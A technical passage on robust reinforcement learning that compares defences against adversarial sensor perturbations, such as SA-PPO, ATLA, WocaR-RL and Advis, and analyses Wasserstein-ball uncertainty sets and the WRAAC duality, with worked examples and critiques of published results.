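TV is the total variation distance, and α = 2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] times the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no policy can lose more than 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if an altered observation shifts less than about 1% of the action probability. The bound motivates the penalty but gives no useful guarantee for most policies.

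For continuous actions, the policy is usually a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ. The penalty on the sampled states is then

κ · ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of Σᵢ [ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ ]²

where i runs over the motors and κ is a weight. If the worst reading moves one motor's mean by 0.2 and σ is 0.5, the state adds ½ × 0.4² = 0.08, multiplied by κ. The maximum is awkward to compute because the gradient is zero at ŝ = s, so plain gradient ascent never leaves its starting point. One solution is to add noise to the gradient steps. The other is convex relaxation, which calculates limits on the network's output that hold for every reading in B(s), and which can also certify how far an action can move.

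On the cart, the penalty brings x and y closer together until the agent ignores its sensor. If a memoryless agent ends up choosing its actions by coin toss, its worst-case return rises from 0 to 0.91, but its return with an accurate sensor falls from 10 to 0.91.

In 2020 tests on three simulated robots, the noisy-gradient version of SA-PPO scored higher than plain PPO both without disturbance and under the most damaging of five attacks. Under attack, the score rose from 734 to 1,403 on the hopper, from 914 to 2,468 on the walker and from 884 to 6,074 on the humanoid. The penalty also worked in the video game Pong, where an attack that changed each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 lowered an ordinary agent's score from a perfect 21 to −21, while the penalised agent still scored 21.

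### Alternating with a learned adversary

The 2020 attacks underestimated how much altered observations could lower an agent's score. In 2021, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained an adversary by reinforcement learning, as the fixed-policy result allows. Their half-cheetah trained with plain PPO scored 7,117 undisturbed and 489 under the strongest older attack, which nearly stopped it. The learned adversary made it run backwards, and it scored −660. For a walker trained with SA-PPO, the lowest score was 3,668 under the older attacks and 2,908 under the learned adversary.

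They then used this adversary for training. In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), the agent and the adversary take turns learning, as in RARL, but the adversary alters readings instead of applying forces. The agent learns from the altered readings, as it would have to in deployment. Training it on the true states gave worse results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried ATLA with a memoryless network and with an LSTM, a network that carries memory from step to step. For each method, they trained 21 agents, attacked them all and reported the one with median robustness. In this table, the first number is the undisturbed score and the second is the lowest score under six kinds of attack.

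| Training | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO, LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
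| ATLA, LSTM and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Giving the agent memory with an LSTM did little without an adversary in training, but it improved ATLA's worst score on every task. Adding the SA-PPO penalty made a large difference on the half-cheetah and on the ant, a four-legged robot with 111 sensor values, but almost none on the walker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that memoryless ATLA outperforms SA-PPO on the hopper and the walker, but in their published scores it is behind on all four tasks, so the evidence for ATLA comes from the versions with memory.

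ATLA's adversary needs its own runs in the simulator, which roughly doubles the samples and computation, and it has to choose a change for every sensor value. A later variant, PA-ATLA, lets the adversary choose a harmful action instead, then uses the agent's gradients to find a sensor reading that brings the agent close to that action. Both variants share RARL's difficulty that each player learns against an opponent that keeps changing. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, identify this mutual dependence as a drawback of alternating training.

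### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL) estimates what the strongest adversary could do from data that ordinary training already collects. Liang, Sun and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. They start from the set of actions that altered readings could make a deterministic agent take in state s:

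A_adv(s) = { π(ŝ) : ŝ in B(s) }

A second critic, trained alongside the usual one, learns to predict

r + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

An ordinary critic would use the action the agent normally takes in s′, while this one uses the worst action the adversary could induce. The reward r and the next state s′ come from ordinary runs, so no attacker has to play. (The adversary alters only the reading of s′ here. Moving s′ itself would change the dynamics, which is the idea behind WRAAC.)

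For the cart's ordinary rule, A_adv contains both pushes in both positions. The critic therefore values a correct push at 1, because a wrong push follows the immediate reward. When the sensor is accurate, the value is 10.

Liang and colleagues prove that repeating this update gives the exact worst-case value if A_adv is exact. For a neural network they compute a larger set by convex relaxation, so the target becomes a lower bound on the true worst case. The policy then trains on its usual objective plus two terms. One favours actions with a high worst-case value. The other is the SA-PPO penalty with a weight for each state,

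w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

which is large where a wrong action would be costly. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the paddle.

On the walker, Liang and colleagues reported a worst-case reward 20% above PA-ATLA's with about half the samples and running time. Their agent also had the highest scores under the strongest attack in four Atari games, though its scores still fell a great deal in most of them. In RoadRunner, it scored 44,156 without an attack and 8,239 under attack, while an agent trained with the SA penalty scored 5,516 under attack. Training on Atari took about 18 hours, compared with 35 for the SA-penalised agent.

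### Minimising counterfactual error

An agent that guards against the worst possible observation may become needlessly cautious. In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) instead have the agent estimate the true state behind an observation. The method and scores described here come from their 2024 preprint, *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*.

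The adversarial counterfactual error is the agent's expected return if its reading were true, minus its expected return given a belief b about the true state. Belaire and colleagues train on a simpler quantity that adds up the differences in reward step by step:

δ(ŝ) = r(ŝ, a) − Σₛ b(s) r(s, a) + γ E[ δ(ŝ′) ]

Here a is the action the agent takes after observing ŝ. PPO normally favours actions with a higher advantage, an estimate of how much better than average an action turned out. The new method subtracts λδ from the advantage, where the weight λ sets how much robustness counts relative to reward.

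The belief covers only states close enough to the reading for the adversary to have produced it. In the simpler of two versions, b(s) is proportional to exp[ KL( π(s) ‖ π(ŝ) ) ], where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This gives more weight to states in which the reading would change the agent's behaviour most, since an adversary would pick such readings. The other version also gives s less weight if the adversary could have done more damage from s with a different reading.

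Suppose the cart's policy pushes left with probability 0.9 after reading +0.05 and 0.1 after reading −0.05. When it reads +0.05, the simpler formula gives an 85% belief that the cart is really at −0.05. The push would earn 0.9 on average if the reading were true but only 0.22 under this belief, so the first step adds an error of 0.68. An agent that pushes left or right with equal probability has no error. As with SA-PPO, minimising the error alone would lead the cart to ignore its sensor, but the reward term counteracts this. On other tasks the two penalties can differ, because SA-PPO penalises any change of action between nearby states, while the counterfactual error penalises only changes that reduce reward.

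Belaire and colleagues bound the gap between δ and the full counterfactual error, but the bound grows with the total variation distance between the next readings with and without an attack. In a deterministic simulator, a small shift in the reading usually pushes that distance to its maximum of 1, which makes the bound uninformative. Their appendix instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which stays small when readings move only slightly.

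In the preprint's tests on the half-cheetah, the more elaborate version scored 5,538 undisturbed and 4,986 under an attack that changes the action as much as possible at each step, compared with 5,220 and 3,530 for WocaR-RL. On the walker, it scored 5,341 and 5,025, compared with 4,594 and 3,928 for WocaR-RL. Such attacks look only one step ahead and can be much weaker than a learned adversary. The plain PPO half-cheetah scored 1,836 under this kind of attack, but −660 under the learned adversary of 2021. Belaire and colleagues also report an advantage against a learned attacker, but they published those results only as curves.

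Their agent bases its belief only on the current reading, so unlike the cart with memory, it cannot use its past actions to work out where it is. As a next step, they suggest building beliefs from several readings, which would take more computation.

### Adversarial importance sampling

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, remove the additional networks as well. Their method, Advis, estimates the worst-case return by reweighting runs that the agent has already made. Convex relaxation first gives the range in which altered readings could place the agent's mean action. For each recorded action that turned out better than expected, Advis takes the lowest probability that this range allows, and for every other action the highest. This gives a worst-case probability π_wc, and the weight of a run is the product over its steps

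ρ = Πₜ π_wc(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

where π_old is the policy that made the run. Suppose two recorded runs returned 10 and 2, an average of 6. If altered readings could make the good run half as likely and the bad one 1.5 times as likely, the estimated worst-case return is (0.5 × 10 + 1.5 × 2) / 2 = 4. Advis can train the agent to raise this estimate directly or to narrow its gap to the ordinary return. Neither choice was best on every task.

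Products of many ratios are unstable. A ratio of 0.9 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of about 0.00003, and a ratio of 1.1 gives almost 14,000. Andam and colleagues therefore compute the weights over short windows of a run, raise ε gradually during training and use estimators that divide by the sum of the weights. The windows make training steadier but shorten the stretch over which Advis can account for accumulating damage.

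The estimate is better seen as an approximation, although Andam and colleagues describe it as unbiased or consistent, depending on the estimator. A real adversary must pick one reading at each step, which fixes the probabilities of all actions together. Advis uses the worst probability for each recorded action separately, so its weights may not correspond to any policy that an adversary could induce.

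They retrained the older methods, all for 2 million steps with the same small memoryless network, and did not add an SA penalty to methods that lack one. They then tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers. The table again gives the undisturbed score and the lowest score under attack. The training times are for the half-cheetah, with Advis run at a batch size close to that of the other methods. RADIAL is an older method that trains on PPO's loss with worst-case action probabilities.

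| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker | Training time (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 1.9 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 2.0 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 3.9 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 2.1 |
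| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 1.4 |

Advis has the highest worst-case score on all three tasks, although its lead over RADIAL on the half-cheetah is well within the spread of the scores. The trade-off is that its undisturbed score is the lowest on the hopper and the second lowest on the walker. On the walker, SA-penalised agents do better than Advis on average over the worst 5% of attackers, and Advis does better only against the most extreme 2% or so.

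WocaR-RL, which led the 2022 comparison, has the lowest worst-case score on every task here. The reversal may come partly from the larger set of attackers and partly from new code, a newer simulator version and different training settings. Andam and colleagues also chose each method's final settings using its results against the same attackers used for the published scores. This favours methods with more combinations of settings to choose from, and the listed ranges allow at least 90 for Advis but at most 72 for the SA penalty.

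The counterfactual-error method is missing from the comparison because it did not converge within 2 million steps in their runs. While retraining, they also found a bug in the original code for the SA penalty. The noise in its noisy-gradient search was far too small early in training, so the search barely left its starting point, where the gradient is zero. Later methods built on that code and inherited the bug, so some older scores may understate what the penalty can do.

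## The Wasserstein distance as a limit on changed dynamics

Most of the adversaries described so far disturb forces, actions or sensor readings. In WR²L and WRAAC, the adversary changes the dynamics themselves, so both methods need a measure of how far the altered dynamics are from the nominal model. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Abdullah, Ren and colleagues, 2019) and *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (Hou, Pang and colleagues, 2020) both use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability mass must be moved, and how far, at least, to turn one distribution into another.

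### Couplings and transport cost

Let P and Q be two distributions of the next state. A coupling ξ is a plan for turning P into Q. It moves an amount of mass ξ(y, z) from each point y to each point z, so that the mass leaving y adds up to P(y) and the mass arriving at z adds up to Q(z). If d(y, z) is the distance between two states, the Wasserstein distance of order p ≥ 1 is

W_p(P, Q) = [ min over ξ of Σ ξ(y, z) d(y, z)^p ]^(1/p)

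with an integral in place of the sum for continuous distributions.

Suppose P puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1, while Q puts half at 0.1 and half at 1.1. One plan shifts each half to the right by 0.1, so the average distance moved is 0.1. Another plan sends the mass at 0 to 1.1 and the mass at 1 to 0.1, for an average distance of 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1. Every other plan is a mixture of these two, so W_1, the smallest average distance, is 0.1. If either distribution has all its mass at one point, only one plan exists, so no minimisation is needed.

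### Two wrong models of one step

Suppose the nominal model predicts a next position of exactly 1. Alternative (a) always gives 1.1. Alternative (b) gives 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 1. Alternative (a) moves all the mass by 0.1 and (b) moves a tenth of it by 1, so W_1 is 0.1 for both. Squaring the distances moved gives 1 × 0.1² = 0.01 for (a) and 0.1 × 1² = 0.1 for (b).

| Measure | (a) always 1.1 | (b) 2 with probability 0.1 |
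|---|---|---|
| W_1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Squared W_2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal model | infinite | infinite |

Total variation does not depend on how far apart the positions are. It would still be 1 if (a) gave 1.0001, and still 0.1 if (b) jumped to 1,000. A limit of 0.1 on total variation therefore allows rare jumps of any size but rules out even a tiny constant error.

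The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite whenever the alternative gives some probability to an outcome that the nominal model rules out. If the nominal model predicts the next state with certainty, any finite limit admits only that model, so the agent gains no robustness. The limit that Nilim and El Ghaoui used works for tables of estimated probabilities, provided the estimate gives every plausible next state some chance. The divergence also depends on the direction of comparison, and measured from (b) to the nominal model it is only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. More generally, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that measures that compare densities point by point become uninformative when two distributions barely overlap.

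Abdullah and colleagues justify their choice by treating the Wasserstein distance as the probability mass moved times the distance it moves. They argue that a simulator can be usable if it has a small constant bias or is occasionally wildly wrong, but not if it is often wildly wrong. A limit of 0.1 on W_1 is consistent with this, since it allows both (a) and (b) but excludes a model that jumps to 2 half the time.

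### The order p

The order determines how a steady small error trades off against a rare large one. If the adversary moves a share m of the mass by a distance D and leaves the rest at the nominal point, the limit W_p ≤ ε requires

m ≤ (ε / D)^p

when D is larger than ε. For ε = 0.1, the highest probability of a jump is:

| Length of jump | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
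| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

At a fixed radius, raising the order p can only shrink the set of allowed dynamics. Both p = 1 and p = 2 allow a steady error of 0.1, but long jumps must be much rarer under p = 2. A designer who worries about sudden, rare failures therefore has reason to prefer p = 1, while a higher order suits a simulator whose main fault is a small bias.

Values of the radius ε from different papers may not be directly comparable. In WR²L, ε limits the average squared W_2 distance, while in WRAAC it limits W_p itself. To allow a constant error of 0.1, ε must be at least 0.01 in WR²L and at least 0.1 in WRAAC.

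### Units and the meaning of distance

A robot's state includes positions, angles and speeds, which the distance d has to combine into a single number. Suppose the state contains a cart's position in metres and a pole's angular speed in radians per second. With straight-line distance and a limit of 0.1, the adversary can shift the position by 0.1 m or the angular speed by 0.1 radians per second. If an engineer then records position in millimetres and keeps the same limit, the adversary can shift the position by only 0.1 mm but can still shift the angular speed by 0.1 radians per second. The agent therefore trains against different disturbances, even though the physical system is the same.

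Zhu and colleagues treat the choice of the distance d as part of the model. For navigation, they suggest using the length of the shortest path, because two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close in a straight line but far apart by any route around it. They also list a badly chosen distance as one reason such methods fail.

One way to judge a distance limit is by how much value the agent can lose within it. Suppose the value of a state under the nominal model changes by at most L per unit of distance. Moving probability mass by a distance d then lowers the value by at most L·d per unit of mass, so a change in dynamics within a W_1 distance of ε lowers the expected next value by at most L·ε. With L = 5 and ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.5 per step. Over an infinite horizon with discount factor γ = 0.99, the total loss is at most 0.99 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 49.5. If one state variable affects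 value much more than the others, L must be large enough for that variable, which makes the bound loose for the rest. Rescaling the variables so that equal distances change the value by roughly equal amounts avoids this.

### Deterministic simulators

A physics simulator such as MuJoCo normally computes a single next state from the current state and action. If f₀(s, a) is the nominal prediction and f_φ(s, a) is the prediction after the adversary has changed the simulator's parameters φ, each distribution is a single point. The only plan moves all the mass from one point to the other, so for every order p

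W_p = ‖ f_φ(s, a) − f₀(s, a) ‖

The squared W_2 in WR²L is then the squared difference between two predicted next states. Total variation would be 0 if the predictions agreed and 1 if they differed at all.

When a block slides across a floor, friction lowers its speed by μgΔt in one time step Δt, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8 m/s². With Δt = 0.01 s, lowering μ from 1.0 to 0.6 changes the predicted speed by 0.4 × 9.8 × 0.01 = 0.039 m/s. The squared distance between the two predicted next states is about 0.0015, ignoring the much smaller change in position. Halving the time step halves the distance for the same change in μ. A Wasserstein radius therefore has a physical meaning only when the units and the time step are specified.

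### A limit everywhere or on average

Hou and colleagues apply the limit at every state and action:

W_p( P(· | s, a), P₀(· | s, a) ) ≤ ε for all s and a

This uncertainty set is rectangular, so the robust Bellman operator can find the worst case one step at a time. But the adversary can also use the full radius in every state. With ε = 0.1, it can push the agent 0.1 in the most harmful direction at every step, a total of 10 over 100 steps. A real simulator's bias would seldom be in the most harmful direction every time.

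Abdullah and colleagues start from the same kind of set, but with continuous states it imposes infinitely many constraints. They replace these with a single limit on the average:

E[ W_2( P_φ(· | s, a), P₀(· | s, a) )² ] ≤ ε

The average runs over states and actions sampled from the nominal simulator. An error in one part of the state space now leaves less room for error elsewhere, but errors in rarely sampled states add little to the average. Suppose the block slides in 10% of the samples and rests in the others, where sliding friction has no effect on the prediction. A limit of 0.0015 at every state allows the friction coefficient to fall by 0.4. The same limit on the average allows a fall of 0.4 × √10, or about 1.26. The coefficient is only 1.0, so the set now includes a frictionless floor.

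The result also depends on which policy generates the samples. WR²L uses one that picks its actions uniformly at random. A legged robot that moves at random soon falls, so the samples probably contain few of the strides a trained policy makes, and the limit may only weakly restrict errors during those strides.

Sharing one allowance also makes the set non-rectangular, so the step-by-step solution no longer applies. Grand-Clément shows that even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can then be NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses a decision process whose worst-case return shows whether a network has a round trip through every node exactly once, a problem already known to be NP-hard. WR²L instead uses a quadratic approximation of the distance to search for a simulator in which the policy performs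 badly, with no guarantee of finding the worst one.

### Dynamics that stay fixed and dynamics that change

In Hou and colleagues' game, the adversary picks new dynamics at every step, whereas WR²L's adversary picks one parameter vector φ, such as a set of masses and friction coefficients, and keeps it fixed for the whole run.

The adversary gains nothing from choosing again when it faces the best policy for WRAAC's rectangular set. The set already contains dynamics that make the worst choice at every state and action, and the adversary can keep those throughout. But dynamics that stay fixed over time can still have different friction in different places. WR²L's single φ excludes this unless the simulator has a separate friction parameter for each place.

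Choosing again at each step does help the adversary when its choices at different states are linked. In an example from Grand-Clément, there are two states, left and right, and the agent has one available action. It earns 1 whenever a step leaves it in the same state. The adversary can send the agent left or right, or mix the two at random, but the same choice must apply in both states. If it alternates so that the agent changes state at every step, the return is 0. If it must fix one mixture for the whole run, the lowest return it can force with γ = 0.9 is about 4.99.

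The earlier example with a good state and a bad state shows the effect on the agent's policy. Again with γ = 0.9, the best return the agent can guarantee is:

| What the adversary may choose | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| One of the two dynamics, for the whole run | 4.29 |
| One of the two dynamics, again at each visit | 2.37 |
| The outcome of each action separately | 0 |

Memory helps only when the adversary chooses once, because the first outcome predicts later ones only in that case. The advantage disappears if the adversary is allowed to choose a fixed, equal mixture of the two dynamics. Both actions then lead to the good state half the time, so the agent has nothing to learn, and its return is 2.37.

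Fixed dynamics are suitable for modeling a floor whose friction is unknown but uniform. Gusts of wind and patchy ground can change conditions from step to step, so it is more realistic to let the dynamics vary in those cases. An agent trained only against fixed dynamics may learn to rely on conditions staying constant, and then perform poorly when they change in deployment.

### Yang's ball of transition kernels

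Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge an earlier use of the Wasserstein distance in Markov decision processes, Yang's *A Convex Optimization Approach to Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2017). Yang limited changes to a distribution over possible transition probabilities and rewards, rather than changes to the transition probabilities themselves. At each state, the adversary may replace the nominal distribution ν with any distribution μ that satisfies W_p(μ, ν) ≤ θ. Yang chose this approach because ordinary robust decision processes treat every member of the uncertainty set alike, even when data suggest that some are more likely, and so often produce over-cautious policies.

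Suppose engineers measure a robot's chance of slipping on ten floors and find 0.1 on nine of them and 0.5 on the tenth. Then ν gives each floor a weight of one tenth, and the average chance of slipping is 0.14. With p = 1 and θ = 0.02, the adversary can raise the chance by 0.02 on every floor, or by 0.2 on a single floor. The distance here is between probabilities of slipping and does not depend on where the robot lands. With the usual norms on lists of probabilities, a model that always puts the robot at position 1.1 is as far from the nominal model, which always puts it at 1, as a model that always puts it at 2. Unlike Yang's ball, WR²L and WRAAC measure distance between next states, so the model that gives 1.1 is closer to the nominal one.

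Yang's one-step update is

v(s) = max over π of [ min over μ of E_μ[ Σₐ π(a) ( r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v′(s′) ) ] ]

where v′ is the value one step later and E_μ averages over the uncertain rewards and transition probabilities. The minimum runs over infinitely many distributions. If ν consists of N equally weighted samples, however, Yang proves that the adversary need only move each sample x̂ᵢ to a new point xᵢ, subject to

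(1/N) Σᵢ d(xᵢ, x̂ᵢ)^p ≤ θ^p

This leaves a finite convex problem. (Yang also writes that the ball grows with p. At a fixed radius it shrinks, and his formula for the effect of p omits the change in the transport cost.)

Yang tested the robust policy on a simulated air conditioner in a room with 21 possible temperatures between 18 and 23 °C. The controller switched the unit on or off at five-minute intervals, and both the occupant's preferences and the effect of switching were uncertain. The distance combined errors in probabilities with errors in rewards, and Yang gave the reward part a weight of 0.001. The ordinary optimal policy had a worst-case reward 21% below that of the robust one. Since the robust policy maximises this worst case, the ordinary policy could not have scored higher, and the test shows only the size of the gap in one simulated room.

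Hou and colleagues object that the method must sample enough transition kernels at each step to approximate ν, which makes it unsuitable for complex tasks.

### When the two kinds of ball are equivalent

*Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) presents problems like Yang's as a generalisation of robust Markov decision processes. Grand-Clément proves that, under certain conditions, they reduce to ordinary robust processes. His result covers finitely many states and actions with a discounted return, and it requires that:

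- the transition probabilities at different states are independent, and the adversary can choose their distributions separately;
- the process draws new transition probabilities at every step, and the agent does not observe them;
- the set of average transition probabilities that the adversary can produce is compact and convex, so that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members.

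The problem then has the same value as a robust Markov decision process whose uncertainty set consists of those averages, and a memoryless policy is optimal. The set is rectangular in a weaker sense than Iyengar's. The adversary chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked, so the optimal policy may need to randomise. The result holds whether the adversary keeps one distribution for the whole run or picks a new one at each step.

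For example, if the floor under the slipping robot changes at random at every step, the robot slips with probability 0.14 each time, whatever happened before. A single floor with a slipping probability of 0.14 would produce the same distribution of runs, so only the average slipping probability matters.

Yang's model meets the second condition because it allows new transition probabilities at each visit to a state. Within his ball, for any order p, the adversary can move the sample average by θ by shifting every sample by θ, and no other plan moves it further. The uncertainty set therefore contains everything within θ of the sample average, as long as no probability reaches 0 or 1. The spread of the samples doesn't affect this set, so the problem no longer uses most of the information about likely and unlikely floors, which was Yang's reason for the approach.

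The equivalence fails if the process draws the transition probabilities once and keeps them. If the floor changes at every step, the chance that two given steps both end in a slip is 0.14², or about 0.02. If the robot stays on one randomly chosen floor, the chance is (9 × 0.1² + 0.5²) / 10 = 0.034, because a first slip makes the slippery floor more likely. The average no longer determines the outcome, and an agent with memory can use early slips to adjust its gait. Grand-Clément notes that this version is intractable in general, even when there are only two possible kernels and the agent knows their probabilities.

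## WRAAC: turning changed dynamics into shifted states

In Hou and colleagues' WRAAC method, the adversary may choose any next-state distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the nominal one. Infinitely many distributions meet that condition, so searching directly for the worst one is impractical. WRAAC instead uses a duality theorem, which lets the adversary shift the nominal model's next state to one that is worse for the agent, with a penalty that grows with the length of the shift.

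### The robust update, written with costs

Hou and colleagues use costs instead of rewards, so the agent minimises and the adversary maximises. Let c(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in state s, and let u(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onward. The robust Bellman operator H turns one estimate of u into the next:

(Hu)(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ · max over Q of E_Q[ u(z) ] ]

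Here Q is any next-state distribution with W_p(Q, P₀(· | s, a)) ≤ ε, and z is a next state drawn from Q. This is Iyengar's operator with the signs reversed and a Wasserstein ball as the uncertainty set.

To state the duality, write y for a next state drawn from the nominal model and define the transport cost

κ(z, y) = ‖z − y‖^p / p, with the allowance δ = ε^p / p

The condition W_p ≤ ε then means that some plan turns the nominal distribution into Q at an average transport cost of at most δ. The worst expected cost is

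max over Q of E_Q[ u(z) ] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + E_y[ max over z of ( u(z) − λκ(z, y) ) ] }

Half of this is easy to check. For any plan within the allowance and any λ ≥ 0,

E[ u(z) ] = E[ u(z) − λκ(z, y) ] + λE[ κ(z, y) ] ≤ E_y[ max over z of ( u(z) − λκ(z, y) ) ] + λδ

so every λ gives an upper bound on the worst case. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved the harder half, that the lowest of these bounds equals the worst case. They wanted to bound risks such as an insurer's ruin when the probability model is wrong. Their theorem requires u to have a finite average under the nominal model and to be upper semicontinuous, which means that wherever u jumps, the point of the jump takes the higher value. *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) later offered a shorter proof.

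The only distribution on the right-hand side is the nominal one, so samples from the nominal simulator are enough to estimate it. The multiplier λ sets the penalty for transport. If the best λ is positive, the adversary uses all the transport the constraint allows. If it is 0, the constraint is loose enough for the adversary to move all the probability to the state that is worst for the agent.

### A worked case

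Suppose the nominal model always leads to the same next state y, the state is a position on a line, and the cost from position z onward is u(z) = z. Take p = 2, so that δ = ε²/2. For a given λ, the adversary maximises

z − λ(z − y)²/2

The derivative is 1 − λ(z − y), so the best shift is 1/λ and the maximum is y + 1/(2λ). The dual is then

λε²/2 + y + 1/(2λ)

Setting its derivative ε²/2 − 1/(2λ²) to zero gives λ = 1/ε. The state shifts to y + ε, and the worst value is ε/2 + y + ε/2 = y + ε. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.005, three choices of λ give:

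| λ | Best shift | Transport cost κ | Bound on the worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | y + 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.005 | y + 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.00125 | y + 0.125 |

At λ = 5 the penalty on transport is too low and the adversary uses four times its allowance, while at λ = 20 the penalty is too high and it uses less than half. Both bounds are valid but loose. If u rises by L per unit of distance instead of 1, the best λ is L/ε and the worst value is L·ε above the nominal value.

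A single shift is not always enough. Suppose instead that the robot fails if it lands at least 1 beyond y, with u = 1 for failure and u = 0 otherwise. Jumping that far has a transport cost of 0.5, so the dual is

0.005λ + max(0, 1 − 0.5λ)

Its minimum is 0.01, at λ = 2. At that λ, staying at y and jumping are equally good for the adversary, and the worst distribution splits the probability, with 1% jumping and 99% staying. If the adversary had to move all the probability at y to one place, the constraint would rule out the jump, and the worst value would be 0. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes restricting the adversary to one shift per sample as a source of optimistic lower bounds on the true worst case.

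The dual still gives the right value of 0.01 in this example if the search over z finds the jump. A search that follows the gradient of u from y will not find it, because u is flat there. The search stays at y, where the transport cost is zero, and the minimisation then drives λ and the estimated worst value to 0.

### Why the updates converge

Hou and colleagues prove convergence in the same way as for the ordinary Bellman update. If one estimate of u is at least as large as another everywhere, it remains so after the update, because the agent's minimum and the adversary's maximum both preserve the order. Adding a constant C to u everywhere adds γC to Hu, because the adversary redistributes probability without changing its total of 1.

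Suppose two estimates u₁ and u₂ differ by at most D at every state. Then u₁ ≤ u₂ + D, so Hu₁ ≤ Hu₂ + γD, and the same holds with u₁ and u₂ exchanged. So each update multiplies the largest difference by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, a difference of 10 falls to 3.5 or less after ten updates. Exactly one function u* therefore satisfies Hu* = u*, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess.

### A deterministic optimal policy

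The agent also has a policy that achieves u* and is deterministic, memoryless and the same at every time step. Hou and colleagues assume that:

- the set of states is compact, so that it is bounded and includes its own boundary;
- the set of actions available in each state is compact;
- the worst-case cost of an action is lower semicontinuous in the action.

The last condition rules out cases where the cost falls towards 1 as the action approaches 0.5 but jumps to 2 at exactly 0.5. Such a state would have no best action. Under the three conditions, every state has a best action, and by a measurable selection theorem, these actions can be combined into one policy.

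Randomising does not help the agent here, because the adversary's choice can depend on the action taken. Tossing a coin between the two actions averages their worst-case costs, and the average cannot be lower than the smaller cost. In the noisy action-robust process of Tessler and colleagues, by contrast, the adversary had to choose before it knew the outcome of the toss.

The proof appears to need one more condition, that the nominal dynamics vary continuously with the state. Without it, the update can turn an upper semicontinuous u into a function that is not upper semicontinuous, and the duality theorem then no longer covers the next update. The costs must also be continuous, which is not strictly true in a task that ends abruptly when a pole passes a certain angle.

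### Sensitivity to δ and p

For a positive λ*, Hou and colleagues give the effect of a larger allowance as

∂u*(s)/∂δ = γλ*

This formula treats the cost from the next state onward as fixed, although that cost also depends on δ. The full derivative adds γ times the derivative at the next state, averaged under the worst-case dynamics.

Suppose a cart's cost at each step equals its position, and the nominal model leaves the cart where it is. With γ = 0.9, starting at position 1 gives a total discounted cost of 10. An adversary with ε = 0.1 pushes the cart 0.1 further at every step, which raises the total to 19. The slope of u is 10, so λ* = 10/0.1 = 100 and the published formula gives 90. The actual derivative of the total with respect to δ is 900, so the formula has the right sign but is too small here by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

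Hou and colleagues also differentiate u* with respect to the order p and conclude that a larger p is preferable when the ball is very large, and a smaller p when it is very small. But their derivative holds δ fixed, so the radius ε = (pδ)^(1/p) changes with p. Going from p = 2 to p = 3 raises ε from 0.1 to about 0.25 when δ = 0.005, but lowers it from 2.45 to 2.08 when δ = 3. Following their advice therefore means choosing the order that gives the adversary the smaller radius, which lowers the worst-case cost without improving the policy.

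### The actor-critic algorithm

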